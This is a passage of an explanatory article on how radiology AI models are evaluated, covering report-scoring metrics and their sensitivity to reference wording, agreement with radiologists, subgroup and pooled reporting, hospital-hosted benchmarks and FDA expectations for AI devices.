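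Nine open models wrote findings sections for 13,533 X-ray studies, and the team scored each section against the original and the rewritten references. Each rewriting produced 36 changes in average score, one for each model on each dataset. The table gives the interquartile range of those changes, divided by the standard deviation of the metric's ordinary scores across models and datasets.

| Metric | Average spread over all rewritings | Largest spread for one rewriting |
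|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

These figures measure how unevenly a rewriting affects the models. If a rewriting lowered every model's average score by the same amount, the spread would be zero and the ranking would not change, but scores from hospitals with different writing habits would still differ. Some rewritings shifted the average scores by 1.5 to 2 times the metric's standard deviation, for example when RadGraph-F1 was computed against references with more anatomical detail.

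GREEN can fail when a reference report is reworded, as it did for one X-ray. CheXagent missed a granuloma, a small and usually harmless scar in the lung, but correctly reported that the pleura was otherwise normal. Against the original reference, GREEN was 0.833, which is what five matches and one error would give. The rewritten reference, which radiologists had judged equivalent, condensed the normal findings into a general statement. The judge no longer matched CheXagent's normal findings to it, and GREEN fell to 0.

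Rewriting the references can also favour models whose reports already resemble the new style. References rewritten to name whole regions instead of separate structures used words such as "cardiomediastinal" more often. On one dataset, MedVersa uses that word in 59.6% of its reports and MedGemma in 0.7%. With these references, MedVersa's RadCliQ score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma's worsened by 0.13.

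Such changes can reverse a comparison. On MIMIC-CXR, the model Libra ranked first on RadCliQ and CheXOne ranked third. When the references covered only the key findings, CheXOne rose to first and Libra fell to second. In a direct comparison of the two, Libra's statistically significant lead became a significant loss in six of the 12 settings, became a tie in four and remained in two.

Libra and CheXOne are an extreme case. The nine models and four datasets allow 144 comparisons between pairs of models. Under RadCliQ, the median rewriting reversed the order and changed the statistical conclusion in 7.0% of them, or about ten. The figure was 7.6% for RadGraph-F1 and 4.7% for RaTEScore, while such reversals were rare for CRIMSON and CheXbert F1. Most rankings therefore stay the same after a single rewriting, but close ones may change.

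The experiment could understate the effect because Jeong and colleagues kept a study's original score when a rewriting could not be applied to its reference, which dilutes the change. Combining several habits, as a terse radiologist would, also generally caused more reversals. The experiment could overstate the effect because it scored only the findings section, so content that a rewriting moved to the impression looked missing.

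Stability alone does not make a metric good. CheXbert F1 is stable partly because it ignores most of what a report contains. CRIMSON is stable partly because it ignores normal findings, which is a problem when a doctor has asked about a pulmonary embolism and the important finding is that there isn't one.

### Why two hospitals get different scores

A report's GREEN score can depend on whether radiologists list normal findings in the reference report. Suppose two hospitals each have a patient with a pleural effusion and a granuloma, and the X-rays look the same. A model writes the same report for both, mentioning the effusion and four normal findings but missing the granuloma. Radiologists at hospital A list all the normal findings, so GREEN counts five matches and one error, a score of 0.83. Radiologists at hospital B list only abnormalities, so GREEN counts one match and one error, a score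 of 0.50.

Real datasets differ in their patients as well as their reporting habits, and which dataset looks harder can depend on the metric. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CheXagent's GREEN score was 29.6 out of 100 on MIMIC-CXR, from one Boston hospital, and 44.5 on ReXGradient, from 79 American sites. Its CheXbert F1 for five common findings fell from 60.1 on MIMIC-CXR to 4.5 on ReXGradient. Reporting habits, sicker patients in Boston and the way F1 treats rare findings could together produce this pattern, but their effects cannot be separated using these scores.

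Jeong and colleagues recommend that a hospital considering a product test it against reports in the hospital's own style, because a useful report fits that style. They recommend that researchers comparing models in general score them against several equivalent versions of each reference and publish the range. Using several versions is the most direct remedy for the problem, but it multiplies the computation needed for the slower metrics and depends on a language model to write the versions.

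### Shared code and a public leaderboard

Two papers can also calculate the same metric differently. RadEval, the open-source toolkit that Xu and colleagues built, gives researchers one implementation of each metric, along with statistical tests and the outputs of several published models. It includes three versions of RadGraph-F1, which differ in what they count as a match. On MIMIC-CXR, they gave the following scores:

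| Model | Loosest version | Middle version | Strictest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert-Plus model | 24.2 | 22.1 | 17.0 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 |

The CheXpert-Plus model clearly scores best on every version of the metric, but comparing its strictest score from one paper with MAIRA-2's loosest from another would make the two look equal. Shared code removes this problem for its users but does not improve reporting habits. RadEval also leaves out several judges that depend on commercial services, and its tests cover English reports from American hospitals.

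ReXrank is a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes four test sets: ReXGradient (10,000 studies), MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray and CheXpert Plus. On 9 September 2026, the leaderboard listed 29 models that write the findings section and nine that write both findings and impression, by Jeong and colleagues' count. Under the instructions on its website, developers first test a model on MIMIC-CXR and then submit it for official scores on a private test set.

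Rajpurkar Lab's *ReXrank Evaluation Metrics* gives the leaderboard's rules. A submission is a file with one generated report per study. The software calculates seven metrics, including BLEU-2, RaTEScore and GREEN, and ranks models by 1 divided by their average RadCliQ, so higher is better. The version of RadCliQ matters, since one sample report scores 4.64 on the older version and 1.94 on the current one. The reciprocal can also exaggerate differences between good models, turning average RadCliQ scores of 0.10 and 0.05 into 10 and 20, so Jeong and colleagues reversed the sign instead.

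ReXrank uses a fixed procedure, so its scores are far easier to compare than figures from separate papers. Its weakness is that it ranks models by RadCliQ, which had the highest median rate of ranking reversals among the clinical metrics that Jeong and colleagues tested. The documentation is also inconsistent. It describes the reference for the full-report task as the whole report in one place and as the impression alone in another. One sample row lists four matched findings, two errors and a GREEN score of 0.5, although the formula gives at least 0.67. Readers should therefore look at all seven metrics, and developers who reuse the software should check a few rows by hand.

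### Do the metrics follow radiologists' judgment?

Researchers test a metric by asking radiologists to count the errors in generated reports and checking whether reports with more errors get worse scores. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which is the share of report pairs that the metric and the radiologists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.2 means that the metric ranks 60% of pairs as the radiologists do, and a τ of 0 is no better than chance.

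For RadEval, radiologists marked the errors in 624 generated reports, three for each of 208 references. GREEN had the best agreement with the radiologists on significant errors, but its τ was only 0.18. RadCliQ reached 0.11, and BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and RadGraph-F1 were statistically no better than chance. CheXbert F1 had a τ of −0.07, so reports with more errors tended to score slightly higher. However, CheXbert F1 had a τ of 0.50 when the comparison was limited to missed findings and to reports on the same study, so a metric can detect one kind of error well and still be misleading as an overall score.

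CT reports are longer and contain more measurements. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight metrics on chest CT reports from seven models. In the first of three tests, a language model rephrased the generated reports. Scores on the word-based metrics fell by 1% to 49%, and changes in RadGraph-F1 ranged from −42% to +69%. GREEN and CRG (a label-based metric designed for CT) were the most stable.

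Next, the team inserted errors into the reference reports and scored the altered versions against the originals. GREEN fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with several. BERTScore fell by only 0.02 with several errors, so it would barely distinguish a correct report from a seriously wrong one.

Finally, clinical experts rated 175 reports on which the metrics disagreed most. GREEN's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.70, RadGraph-F1's was 0.53, and the word-based metrics' were between 0.26 and 0.35. CRG's was negative, although its scores were stable when reports were rephrased. The ranking is useful, but GREEN's 0.70 comes from two reviewers, one dataset and unusually contentious reports. Nobody independently checked that the rephrased reports kept their meaning, so some of the score changes may reflect real changes in content.

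### Recording every finding

A single score does not show which findings a model got wrong. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, use a language model to build a record that a radiologist can inspect. The software works in three steps:

1. It splits both reports into single findings, normal ones included, and gives each a level of urgency.
2. It matches findings that concern the same structure and abnormality. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form one match with a contradiction, so the model gets one error instead of a missed finding plus a false one.
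3. It grades each match on ten attributes, such as side, severity, diagnosis and size, and counts the errors that could affect care.

In the paper's example, a doctor has ordered a scan to rule out pulmonary embolism. The generated report omits the reference's "no pulmonary embolism", contradicts its finding of pulmonary edema and adds a pneumonia that the reference does not mention, for a total of three significant errors. Omitting a routine normal finding does not count as an error, so RadMatch should be less sensitive than GREEN to how many normal findings a radiologist lists. Jeong and colleagues did not test RadMatch, so this advantage is still unmeasured.

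With Gemma 4 as its judge, RadMatch reached a τ of 0.79 on ReXVal, a set of 200 chest X-ray reports, compared with 0.81 between radiologists. On the RadMatch team's own set of 300 CT reports, it reached 0.45 for significant errors, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON and 0.40 between radiologists. For all errors, it reached 0.53, well below the 0.69 between radiologists.

Three radiologists also reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They disagreed more often with its urgency ratings, and downgraded 25 of the 100 errors it had marked as significant.

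The three steps add little accuracy. Asking the same judge for the number of significant errors in one request gave about as good agreement, and for all errors on CT the agreement was better (0.66 against 0.53). The benefit of RadMatch is that someone can check and correct each error, but one pair of CT reports takes about 50 seconds on two consumer graphics cards.

Corbière and colleagues also tested whether a model's draft is better than a standard normal report. For each dataset, they wrote one template containing only normal findings and used it for every patient without looking at the images. The template reports no disease, so all its errors are missed findings. For a patient with three significant findings, the template makes three errors, while a model that reports one of the three and two false ones makes four.

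On MIMIC-CXR, the template averaged 2.53 significant errors per report and the best model, CheXagent-2, averaged 2.08. Across three chest X-ray datasets, models beat the template in 6 of 30 tests. On CT, models did significantly worse than the template in 38 of 41 tests. Some models seemed to report the same findings regardless of the image. For example, Merlin reported a previous hysterectomy in 84% of abdominal scans, and in 86% of those whose reference report described a prostate.

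The template's error count also helps in judging a dataset. On IU X-ray, where most patients are healthy, the best model left 0.37 significant errors per report, barely fewer than the template's 0.38. On the abdominal CT scans that came with Merlin, the template left 5.34.

RadMatch treats any finding missing from the reference report as absent, so it can penalise a correct report. The team calculated that, on two of the four CT datasets, 43% to 69% of the best-placed model's unsupported claims would have to be harmless or true for the model to tie with the template. Omissions in the references would have to be very common to explain why it scored below the template on those datasets.

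### Asking questions about the report

Doctors read reports to answer questions, so *ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a generated report by how well a judge can answer questions from that report alone. A language model extracts the findings from each reference report and turns them into multiple-choice questions, such as where a lesion is or how large it is. Other questions cover findings that the reference does not mention. The final set has about 660,000 questions for 6,857 reports.

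The score combines two parts:

$$\text{QAScore} = \frac{2PN}{P + N}, \qquad N = e^{-\lambda \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

*P* is the share of questions about real findings that the judge answers correctly. FPR is the share of absent findings that the generated report presents as real, and λ sets the penalty for these false findings. If the judge finds no evidence that an effusion exists, every question about that effusion counts as wrong. A report that mentions none of the real findings has a *P* of zero and scores zero, however few false findings it contains.

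On 100 chest X-ray reports that two radiologists had marked, QAScore's τ was 0.39 and GREEN's was 0.31. This is a modest improvement on a small sample, and one older model wrote all 100 reports. The questions still depend on the reference, and a more detailed reference produces more of them. The average ranges from 64 per report on one abdominal CT dataset to 109 on MIMIC-CXR. QAScore therefore reduces the influence of wording more than that of detail.

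Shi and colleagues also scored current models. GPT-5.4 was the best on MIMIC-CXR, with 0.61, and scored 0.22 on abdominal CT. The CT score partly reflects how the team prepared the images, since they sent only three slices per scan to models they reached through online services.

### Scoring without a reference

A hospital that uses a model to draft reports has no reference at the moment the draft appears. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, compare the draft with the image instead. MedGemma estimates the probability that each of 69 findings is present on the X-ray, and descriptions from a second image-reading model can raise the estimate. A language model then marks whether the draft reports each finding, denies it or leaves it out. If the estimated probability is *I*, the draft earns

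$$s = \begin{cases} I - 0.75 & \text{if it reports the finding} \\ 0.25 - I & \text{if it denies the finding} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not mention it} \end{cases}$$

If the estimate for an effusion is 0.80, a report gains 0.05 points for saying there is one and loses 0.55 for denying it. The software weights each finding by its relevance to the reason for the scan and by the confidence of the estimate, then divides the total by the best possible score for that X-ray.

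The team tested RadRef on pairs of ReXVal reports about the same X-ray. RadRef ordered 73.1% of the pairs as radiologists did, compared with 73.9% for GREEN and 76.9% for CRIMSON. These figures leave out ties, and RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs. When ties count as half correct, RadRef's agreement with radiologists was 64.3%.

RadRef did better on missed findings than on false ones. In a second test, two radiologists marked 100 reports that models had written for MIMIC-CXR patients. For false findings, RadRef's ordering agreed with the two radiologists on 50% and 52% of pairs, about chance, while CRIMSON's agreed with both on 76%. A separate score that counts only contradicted claims did slightly better than RadRef, at 53% and 62%.

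Scoring without a reference report avoids bias from the reference author's habits, but the score still depends on how the draft is written. In the paper's worked example, a radiologist's report earned 0.01 for an effusion that the MAIRA-2 model had missed, while both reports earned 0.08 for stating that there was no pneumothorax. A draft that lists many normal findings can therefore gain credit more easily than one that finds a subtle abnormality. The scores also reflect MedGemma's mistakes, so a drafting model that misreads images in the same way would score too high. RadRef ignores a finding's side, its severity and any change since an earlier scan, and the team has tested it only on MIMIC-CXR, which may have been in the models' training data. It seems better suited to flagging drafts for a second look than to ranking models.

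### Comparing the agreement figures

Developers present agreement with radiologists as the main evidence for a new metric, but these figures depend on the test as much as the metrics do. GREEN appears in four of the tests, and its τ ranges from 0.18 to 0.63:

| Test | GREEN | Other metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 624 generated reports, significant errors | 0.18 | RadMatch 0.52 |
| 100 generated reports, all errors | 0.31 | QAScore 0.39 |
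| ReXVal, same X-ray only, missed and false findings | 0.40 | CRIMSON 0.48, RadRef 0.35 |
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.63 | CRIMSON 0.65, RadMatch 0.79 |

RadRef's 0.35 and QAScore's 0.39 therefore do not show which is better. The last two rows use the same reports. The reports in ReXVal are also unusual because researchers took them from other patients' records by searching for texts that scored well on older metrics. A metric that works on them may do worse on model-written reports.

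Schwartz and colleagues found another reason for high figures on ReXVal. When they pooled reports from different patients, the number of errors that radiologists counted correlated with report length alone (τ = 0.55). A metric could therefore appear to agree with radiologists just by giving longer reports lower scores. Comparing only reports on the same scan reduces this problem because they all describe the same patient. Developers who publish a pooled figure should give the figure for report length alongside it, so that readers can see how much the metric adds.

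## Reporting results by subgroup and combining datasets

A tester who has scored every answer still has to turn the scores into a table. A single average is the easiest result to read, but it depends on how many cases come from each scanner. Suppose two models have the following accuracies on two scanners:

| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | Average if 80% of cases come from scanner 1 | Average if 20% do | Average with equal weights |
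|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 66% | 75% |
| Model B | 85% | 70% | 82% | 73% | 77.5% |

Model A's first average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. It leads by 2 points when most cases come from scanner 1 and trails by 7 when most come from scanner 2, so two teams could test the same models correctly and disagree about which is better. Model A leads whenever scanner 1 supplies more than two-thirds of the cases, so a hospital needs the scores for each scanner, not just the average, to choose a model for its own machines.

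### The cost of splitting the cases

Stratified reporting gives the results separately for each subgroup, or stratum, but each result then rests on fewer cases. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side by roughly

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 points either way with 1,000 cases and 12 points with 40. A test set of 1,000 cases spread evenly over five scanners and five hospitals has 40 cases for each combination, so a measured accuracy of 80% on one combination has an interval of 68% to 92%. About 250 cases per combination would narrow the interval to 5 points either way.

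The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model gets all 40 cases right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although an exact calculation shows the true accuracy could be as low as 91%.

Sensitivity is calculated only from the positive cases. The chest X-ray benchmark by Xu and colleagues includes about 161,000 images from Jinling Hospital in Nanjing, but only 21 of them are labeled "infiltration". If a model found 17 of the 21, its sensitivity would be 81%, plus or minus 17 points.

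Splitting results into subgroups also produces differences that are due to chance. With 25 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* applied it across 13 findings, which makes each confidence interval nearly 50% wider.

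### Choosing the strata

Testers should choose the strata before they run any model, because someone who looks at enough subgroups afterwards will find one that favours almost any model. Six are worth considering for most image tests:

| Stratum | How to assign cases | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Maker and model from the DICOM header | Wrong or missing header entries |
| View | Standing or portable X-ray, front or side | Portable images mostly show sicker patients |
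| Site | The hospital that took the image | Hospital, device and labels vary together |
| Size of the finding | Millimetres, from an outline or a report | Many datasets record only the finding's name |
| Image quality | A grade from someone who has not seen the models' answers | Few datasets record it |
| Prevalence | Share of positive cases, or each patient's risk before the scan | Rare findings leave very few positive cases |

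Crossing all six variables would leave most combinations empty. A tester can instead report one table per variable and cross only the pairs most likely to be confounded, such as device and view.

A performance gap between devices can also come from a fault in the data. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) compared results on the six most common scanner makers in its dataset. Performance was 6% lower on Fujifilm images than on Carestream images, which had the best results. The paper's likely explanation is that some original Fujifilm images had a header tag marking them as "derived", meaning that software had produced them from other images. A hospital with Fujifilm machines therefore can't assume that the machines caused the gap.

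The paper's comparisons are harder to interpret because it used the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be higher where a finding is more common. The paper attributes a lower score in outpatients to more varied imaging and patients, but outpatients usually have fewer abnormalities, and that alone would lower the score. Sensitivity and specificity are safer for comparing subgroups.

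### Testing two models on the same cases

For each stratum, a table should give the numbers of positive and negative cases, the result and its confidence interval. Overlap between two models' intervals is a poor test of whether the models differ when both answered the same questions, though readers often rely on it.

Suppose model A gets 160 of 200 portable X-rays right and model B gets 150. Their accuracies are 80% and 75%, and the intervals, about 6 points either way, overlap widely. Whether the gap is convincing depends on how often the models disagree. If only A is right on 12 X-rays and only B is right on 2, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time between equally good models. If only A is right on 30 and only B on 20, a split at least that uneven would happen about 20% of the time. The gap is 5 points in both cases, but only the first is good evidence that A is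 better. McNemar's test makes this comparison, and it requires each model's answer to each case.

If model A's lead over model B is statistically significant on 1,000 cases from scanner 1 but not on 40 cases from scanner 2, the second sample may be too small to show the lead. To show that the lead depends on the scanner, testers have to test whether its size differs between the two scanners.

### Combining datasets

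Any average over strata or datasets is a weighted sum:

$$\text{average} = \sum_{s} w_s \, a_s$$

Here *a* is the result in stratum *s*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Pooling all the cases weights each stratum by its share of the cases, so the largest stratum dominates. Equal weights avoid this but give small strata a large influence. With 1,000 cases in one stratum, 40 in the other and 80% accuracy in both, the confidence interval is ±2.4 points for the pooled average and ±6.3 points for the equally weighted one. Either choice is acceptable, but a paper has to state which it used.

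Pooling scores from several hospitals before calculating an AUROC is a more serious mistake. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, 82% of the 5,269 images in the German collection Thorax XR show a fracture, compared with 2.7% of the 62,838 images from the Spanish collection PadChest. A program that recognised only which collection an X-ray came from, and gave every German image the higher score, would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each collection. On the pooled images its AUROC would be about 0.85, because most images with a fracture are German and nearly all the images without one are Spanish. Image encoders retain information about an image's origin, so a real model's pooled score could be inflated in the same way. Calculating the metric within each dataset and then averaging, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

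### Ten models, twelve datasets, six countries

Xu and colleagues' study, revised in 2026, is the largest head-to-head comparison of chest X-ray models so far, with 466,135 images from 12 datasets. Seven datasets are public: five American, one Spanish and one Vietnamese. The other five come from hospitals in China, Japan and Germany and supply 385,559 images. Two of these five, Jinling and the German collection TAIX Ray, account for 81% of all the images, so a pooled average would mostly reflect performance at two hospitals.

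Three of the ten models are ordinary image classifiers, five match images with text, and one, CheXagent, writes answers. The tenth is a classifier that the team trained on the output of CheXagent's image encoder. For the nine models that give scores, the team compared specificity at 95% sensitivity.

The team calculated the metric for each finding in each dataset, averaged it over the datasets that label the finding, and then averaged the results over all findings. Pleural effusion, labeled in ten datasets, therefore counts as much as tuberculosis, labeled only in PadChest. This keeps common labels from dominating, but 25 of the 52 findings are each labeled in only one dataset, so a large part of a model's average can depend on how one hospital defines each of them.

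Models that recognise only a fixed list of findings skip the rest, which may be harder. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only the combinations of dataset and finding that all nine scoring models could attempt. MAVL and MedKLIP led both rankings.

MAVL and MedKLIP both have an average specificity of 0.37, with confidence intervals of 0.31 to 0.44 and 0.30 to 0.44, respectively. These intervals are based on the variation between findings, so they are wide mainly because some findings are much harder than others. They are little help in judging whether one model is better than another on the same X-rays.

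The three best models had specificities of 0.42 to 0.43 on the public datasets. On the hospital datasets, specificity fell by 0.09 for MedKLIP (to about 0.33), 0.13 for MAVL and 0.15 for DenseNet, an ordinary classifier. Xu and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks overstate performance on new hospital data. This is probably right, particularly for DenseNet, whose training data included images from five of the seven public datasets.

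The size of the fall is less certain, because the two groups of datasets also differ in the findings they cover and the sources of their labels. Four of the five hospital datasets came as DICOM files, compared with two of the seven public ones, so converting DICOM files to ordinary images could explain some of the gap.

The team divided the findings into small and large by how much of the X-ray each typically occupies, and fixed the groups before calculating any results.

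| Extent | Examples | Average specificity, nine models | Three best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal (17 findings) | Nodule, fracture | 0.15 | about 0.21 |
| Regional (25 findings) | Pneumonia, pneumothorax | 0.23 | not given |
| Diffuse (10 findings) | Fluid in the lungs, enlarged heart | 0.34 | 0.45–0.47 |

Seven of the nine models followed this order. The groups depend on the name of the finding, not its size in each image, so a large mass counts as focal and a small pleural effusion as diffuse. A tester with outlines of the findings could measure the effect of size more directly.

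MAVL, MedKLIP and DenseNet were the top three models in four of the six countries. In Germany, DenseNet came fourth. In Spain, the ResNet classifier led with 0.48, and MAVL came fourth with 0.40. Spain, Japan and Vietnam each have only one dataset, so their rankings could reflect one hospital's patients, machines or labels as easily as anything about the country. ResNet may also have had an advantage in Spain because its developers trained it partly on PadChest, the only Spanish dataset.

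The newest of the ten models dates from 2024, and none is a general-purpose assistant, so the figures do not show how well current VLMs read chest X-rays. The changes in ranking still show how much the choice of dataset can reorder models given the same test.

### Scoring images that stay in the hospital

Hospitals often cannot share patients' images, so Xu and colleagues arranged for the models to run inside the hospitals. Local radiology teams prepared the reference labels before any model ran. Hospital staff then ran the models and sent out only an anonymised score and label for each image, and the central team calculated the metrics. Developers can add newer models by writing a wrapper, a short piece of code that the benchmark's software uses to call the model.

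The paper is inconsistent about whether labels leave the hospitals. According to its description of the method, anonymised labels do, but according to its description of the wrapper system, no patient's labels will. A hospital considering taking part should settle this first.

Besides protecting privacy, this arrangement keeps the images out of later models' training data. TAIX Ray, which holds more than half of the hospital images, became public in February 2026. None of the ten models could have learned from it, but newer models could.

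Under this arrangement, however, the central team cannot look at an X-ray to find out why a score is odd, so if a hospital accidentally sent inverted images to the models, the mistake might go unnoticed. The arrangement works best with downloadable models, because a hospital that uses a company's online service has to send the image to the company.

Xu and colleagues published 36,885 rows of results, each with a confidence interval and the numbers of positive and negative cases. Readers can combine these results using their own weights, but they cannot run a paired test between two models because the rows contain no results for individual images.

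### Grouping patients by risk before the scan

Doctors order a scan because they suspect something, and the pre-test probability is how strongly they suspect it. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (September 2025) showed, using effusion, that a classifier's AUROC can be much lower among patients who were already likely to have the finding. It also describes how to form such groups when nobody recorded a probability.

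The team used MIMIC-CXR patients who had been in hospital before. A language model converted the discharge summaries from earlier stays into numbers, which a classifier used to estimate how likely each finding was on the next X-ray. For each finding, the team divided the 20,770 test X-rays into the lowest-risk quarter, the middle half and the highest-risk quarter. Results also differed between patients whose earlier notes mentioned the finding and the rest, so a tester without a classifier could use a simple word search of those notes.

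An X-ray may show traces of a patient's history, and a model could use these instead of the finding itself. To examine this, the team paired every X-ray that had a finding with one that did not but had nearly the same estimated probability. Performance fell substantially on these pairs. In a second test, the team kept all the X-rays but gave each a weight:

$$w = \frac{P(\text{label})}{P(\text{label given the earlier notes})}$$

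If 20% of patients have an effusion, a patient with an effusion whose predicted probability was 5% gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and one whose predicted probability was 60% gets 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. The weighted cases behave like a population in which the notes don't help predict the diagnosis. Performance also fell with this weighting, but by less.

One explanation is that the classifiers partly recognised patients with a risky history. Another is that high-risk patients without the finding have other abnormalities that resemble it, which makes them harder for anyone to classify. The team could not rule out either. Both possibilities matter when comparing devices, because many high-risk patients are imaged on portable machines. The paper cites Badgeley and colleagues (2019), who found that a hip-fracture model did no better than chance once the analysis controlled for factors such as the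 scanner's type and maker.

### Teaching cases and routine cases

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) kept teaching cases from the internet separate from routine hospital cases, although testers often combine the two. Its benchmark, RadM-Bench, has 360 English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public collection, and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Each model received a patient's history and key images and listed five possible diagnoses. Two radiologists graded the diagnoses from 0 to 3, and a correct diagnosis earned less if it was lower on the list.

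| Model | Teaching cases | Routine cases | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

On the teaching cases, o3 scored more than twice as high as InternVL3. On the routine cases, all six models scored within 0.11 points of each other, with confidence intervals of about ±0.1. A hospital looking only at the average in the last column might conclude that o3 is far better for routine work, which the routine cases do not support. All these models have successors, so the difference between the two sets of results matters more than the scores.

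Subgroup scores can also show how much of a gap between two datasets comes from their mix of cases. Rare diseases make up 46% of the teaching cases and 9% of the routine ones, and in the teaching set o3 scored higher on rare diseases (1.26) than on common ones (1.04). If the teaching set had the routine set's share of rare diseases, o3's score would be 0.914 × 1.04 + 0.086 × 1.26 = 1.06. The difference in disease mix therefore accounts for only about 0.08 of o3's 0.35-point fall from the teaching set to the routine set.

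Language does not seem to explain the rest. When the team translated the Chinese histories into English and reran the same 360 cases, all ten models in the study scored lower, nine of them significantly on a paired test. Translation may itself have lost information, so the rerun may not isolate the effect of language. The models may also have seen the public teaching cases during training, and those cases had a median of six images, compared with two for the routine cases.

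### What the FDA expects

US regulations require results by device for some kinds of software. One rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, covers software that must improve the performance of the people who read the images. The test set must have enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by how the images were acquired, to give an estimate and a confidence interval for each, but the rule sets no minimum number. For medical image analyzers, a category of FDA-regulated software, the labelling must describe compatible imaging hardware and summarise results by confounders such as disease stage and imaging equipment, according to FindLaw's *Medical image analyzer*. A separate eCFR rule for machine-learning software that takes measurements from images requires a description of such subgroups in the training data.

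FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance that would apply similar expectations to AI devices in general. In it, the FDA recommends that makers:

- report performance by patient characteristics, geographic site and data collection equipment
- give a confidence interval with every estimate
- repeat the subgroup analysis for each operating point that a user can select
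- list compatible devices and acceptable scanning protocols
- test at several sites, for example at least three in different parts of the United States.

The draft warns that good results in some subgroups can hide poor results in others. According to FDA Law Blog's summary of the draft, *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), makers should also plan the subgroup analysis in advance and test on data from different sites than the training data.

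The draft is not binding and is marked "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reported in October 2026 that the FDA's top priorities for the following 12 months included finishing it and drafting advice on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) had asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Makers of software that drafts whole reports therefore have no final FDA guidance on how to break down their results.

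Results by subgroup also matter after a product reaches hospitals. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) found that the performance of two commercial models in practice differed from the figures their makers had given the FDA, and that results varied with the severity and location of the clot. It cites a pooled analysis of FDA-approved embolism software in which specificity was 0.94 in internal tests and 0.88 in external ones, so the share of patients without an embolism who were wrongly flagged was 6% in internal tests and 12% in external ones. The paper recommends routinely reporting results by subgroup and keeping the current summary metrics.

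### One leaderboard or several tables

A single leaderboard is quick to read, tests every model the same way and gives developers a clear target. It also limits selective reporting. Xu and colleagues' benchmark has 166 combinations of dataset and finding, so nine scoring models produce up to 1,494 specificities, and most developers could find a few that make their model look good. For example, ResNet's developers could correctly report that it had the best result in Spain.

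A single leaderboard can mislead because its weights rarely match any hospital's patients, and a high average can hide a failure on one scanner or finding. Xu and colleagues argue that a model's rank on one overall leaderboard is not enough to justify using it in a hospital. Their results support this, since the models' ranking changed with the country and the finding.

The two formats work best together, so a benchmark can publish one headline average with its weights, the lowest result in any large stratum, and a file of counts for every stratum. In the two-scanner example, model B averages 77.5% with equal weights, against 75% for the other model, and its lowest result is 70%, against 60%. The benchmark should also try several reasonable sets of weights. If one model leads in every stratum, a single ranking is enough because no weights can change the order. If the order changes, the leaderboard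 should show the models as tied or give separate rankings.

A hospital can use the file of counts to calculate an average for its own mix of scanners. The result is only an estimate, because a model's accuracy on scanner 2 could differ for the hospital's own patients.

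## Checking whether two published results can be compared

A reader can compare two papers' scores if both teams did the same thing at every step from the stored scan to the final number, or if the reader can work out how much any differences affect the scores. The steps are easiest to check in the order they happen.

### What to look for, and where

The first thing to check is whether both papers tested their models on the same cases. A paper's data section usually gives a number, but that number may count patients, studies, images or questions. Using a dataset with the same name doesn't guarantee the same cases, because datasets change. MedVision's *Dataset versions & statistics* lists annotation versions from 1.0.0 to 1.4.0, and the test samples depend on which version a team loads. The best evidence is a list of case identifiers in each paper's code repository. If both teams also published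 their results for each case, the reader can compare the models on the cases they share.

The next step is to compare how the two papers rendered their images. Each paper's preprocessing paragraph should give the window, the image size and the handling of polarity. If it doesn't, these details are usually in the function that loads the images, which a reader can find by searching the code for words such as "window", "resize" or "MONOCHROME1".

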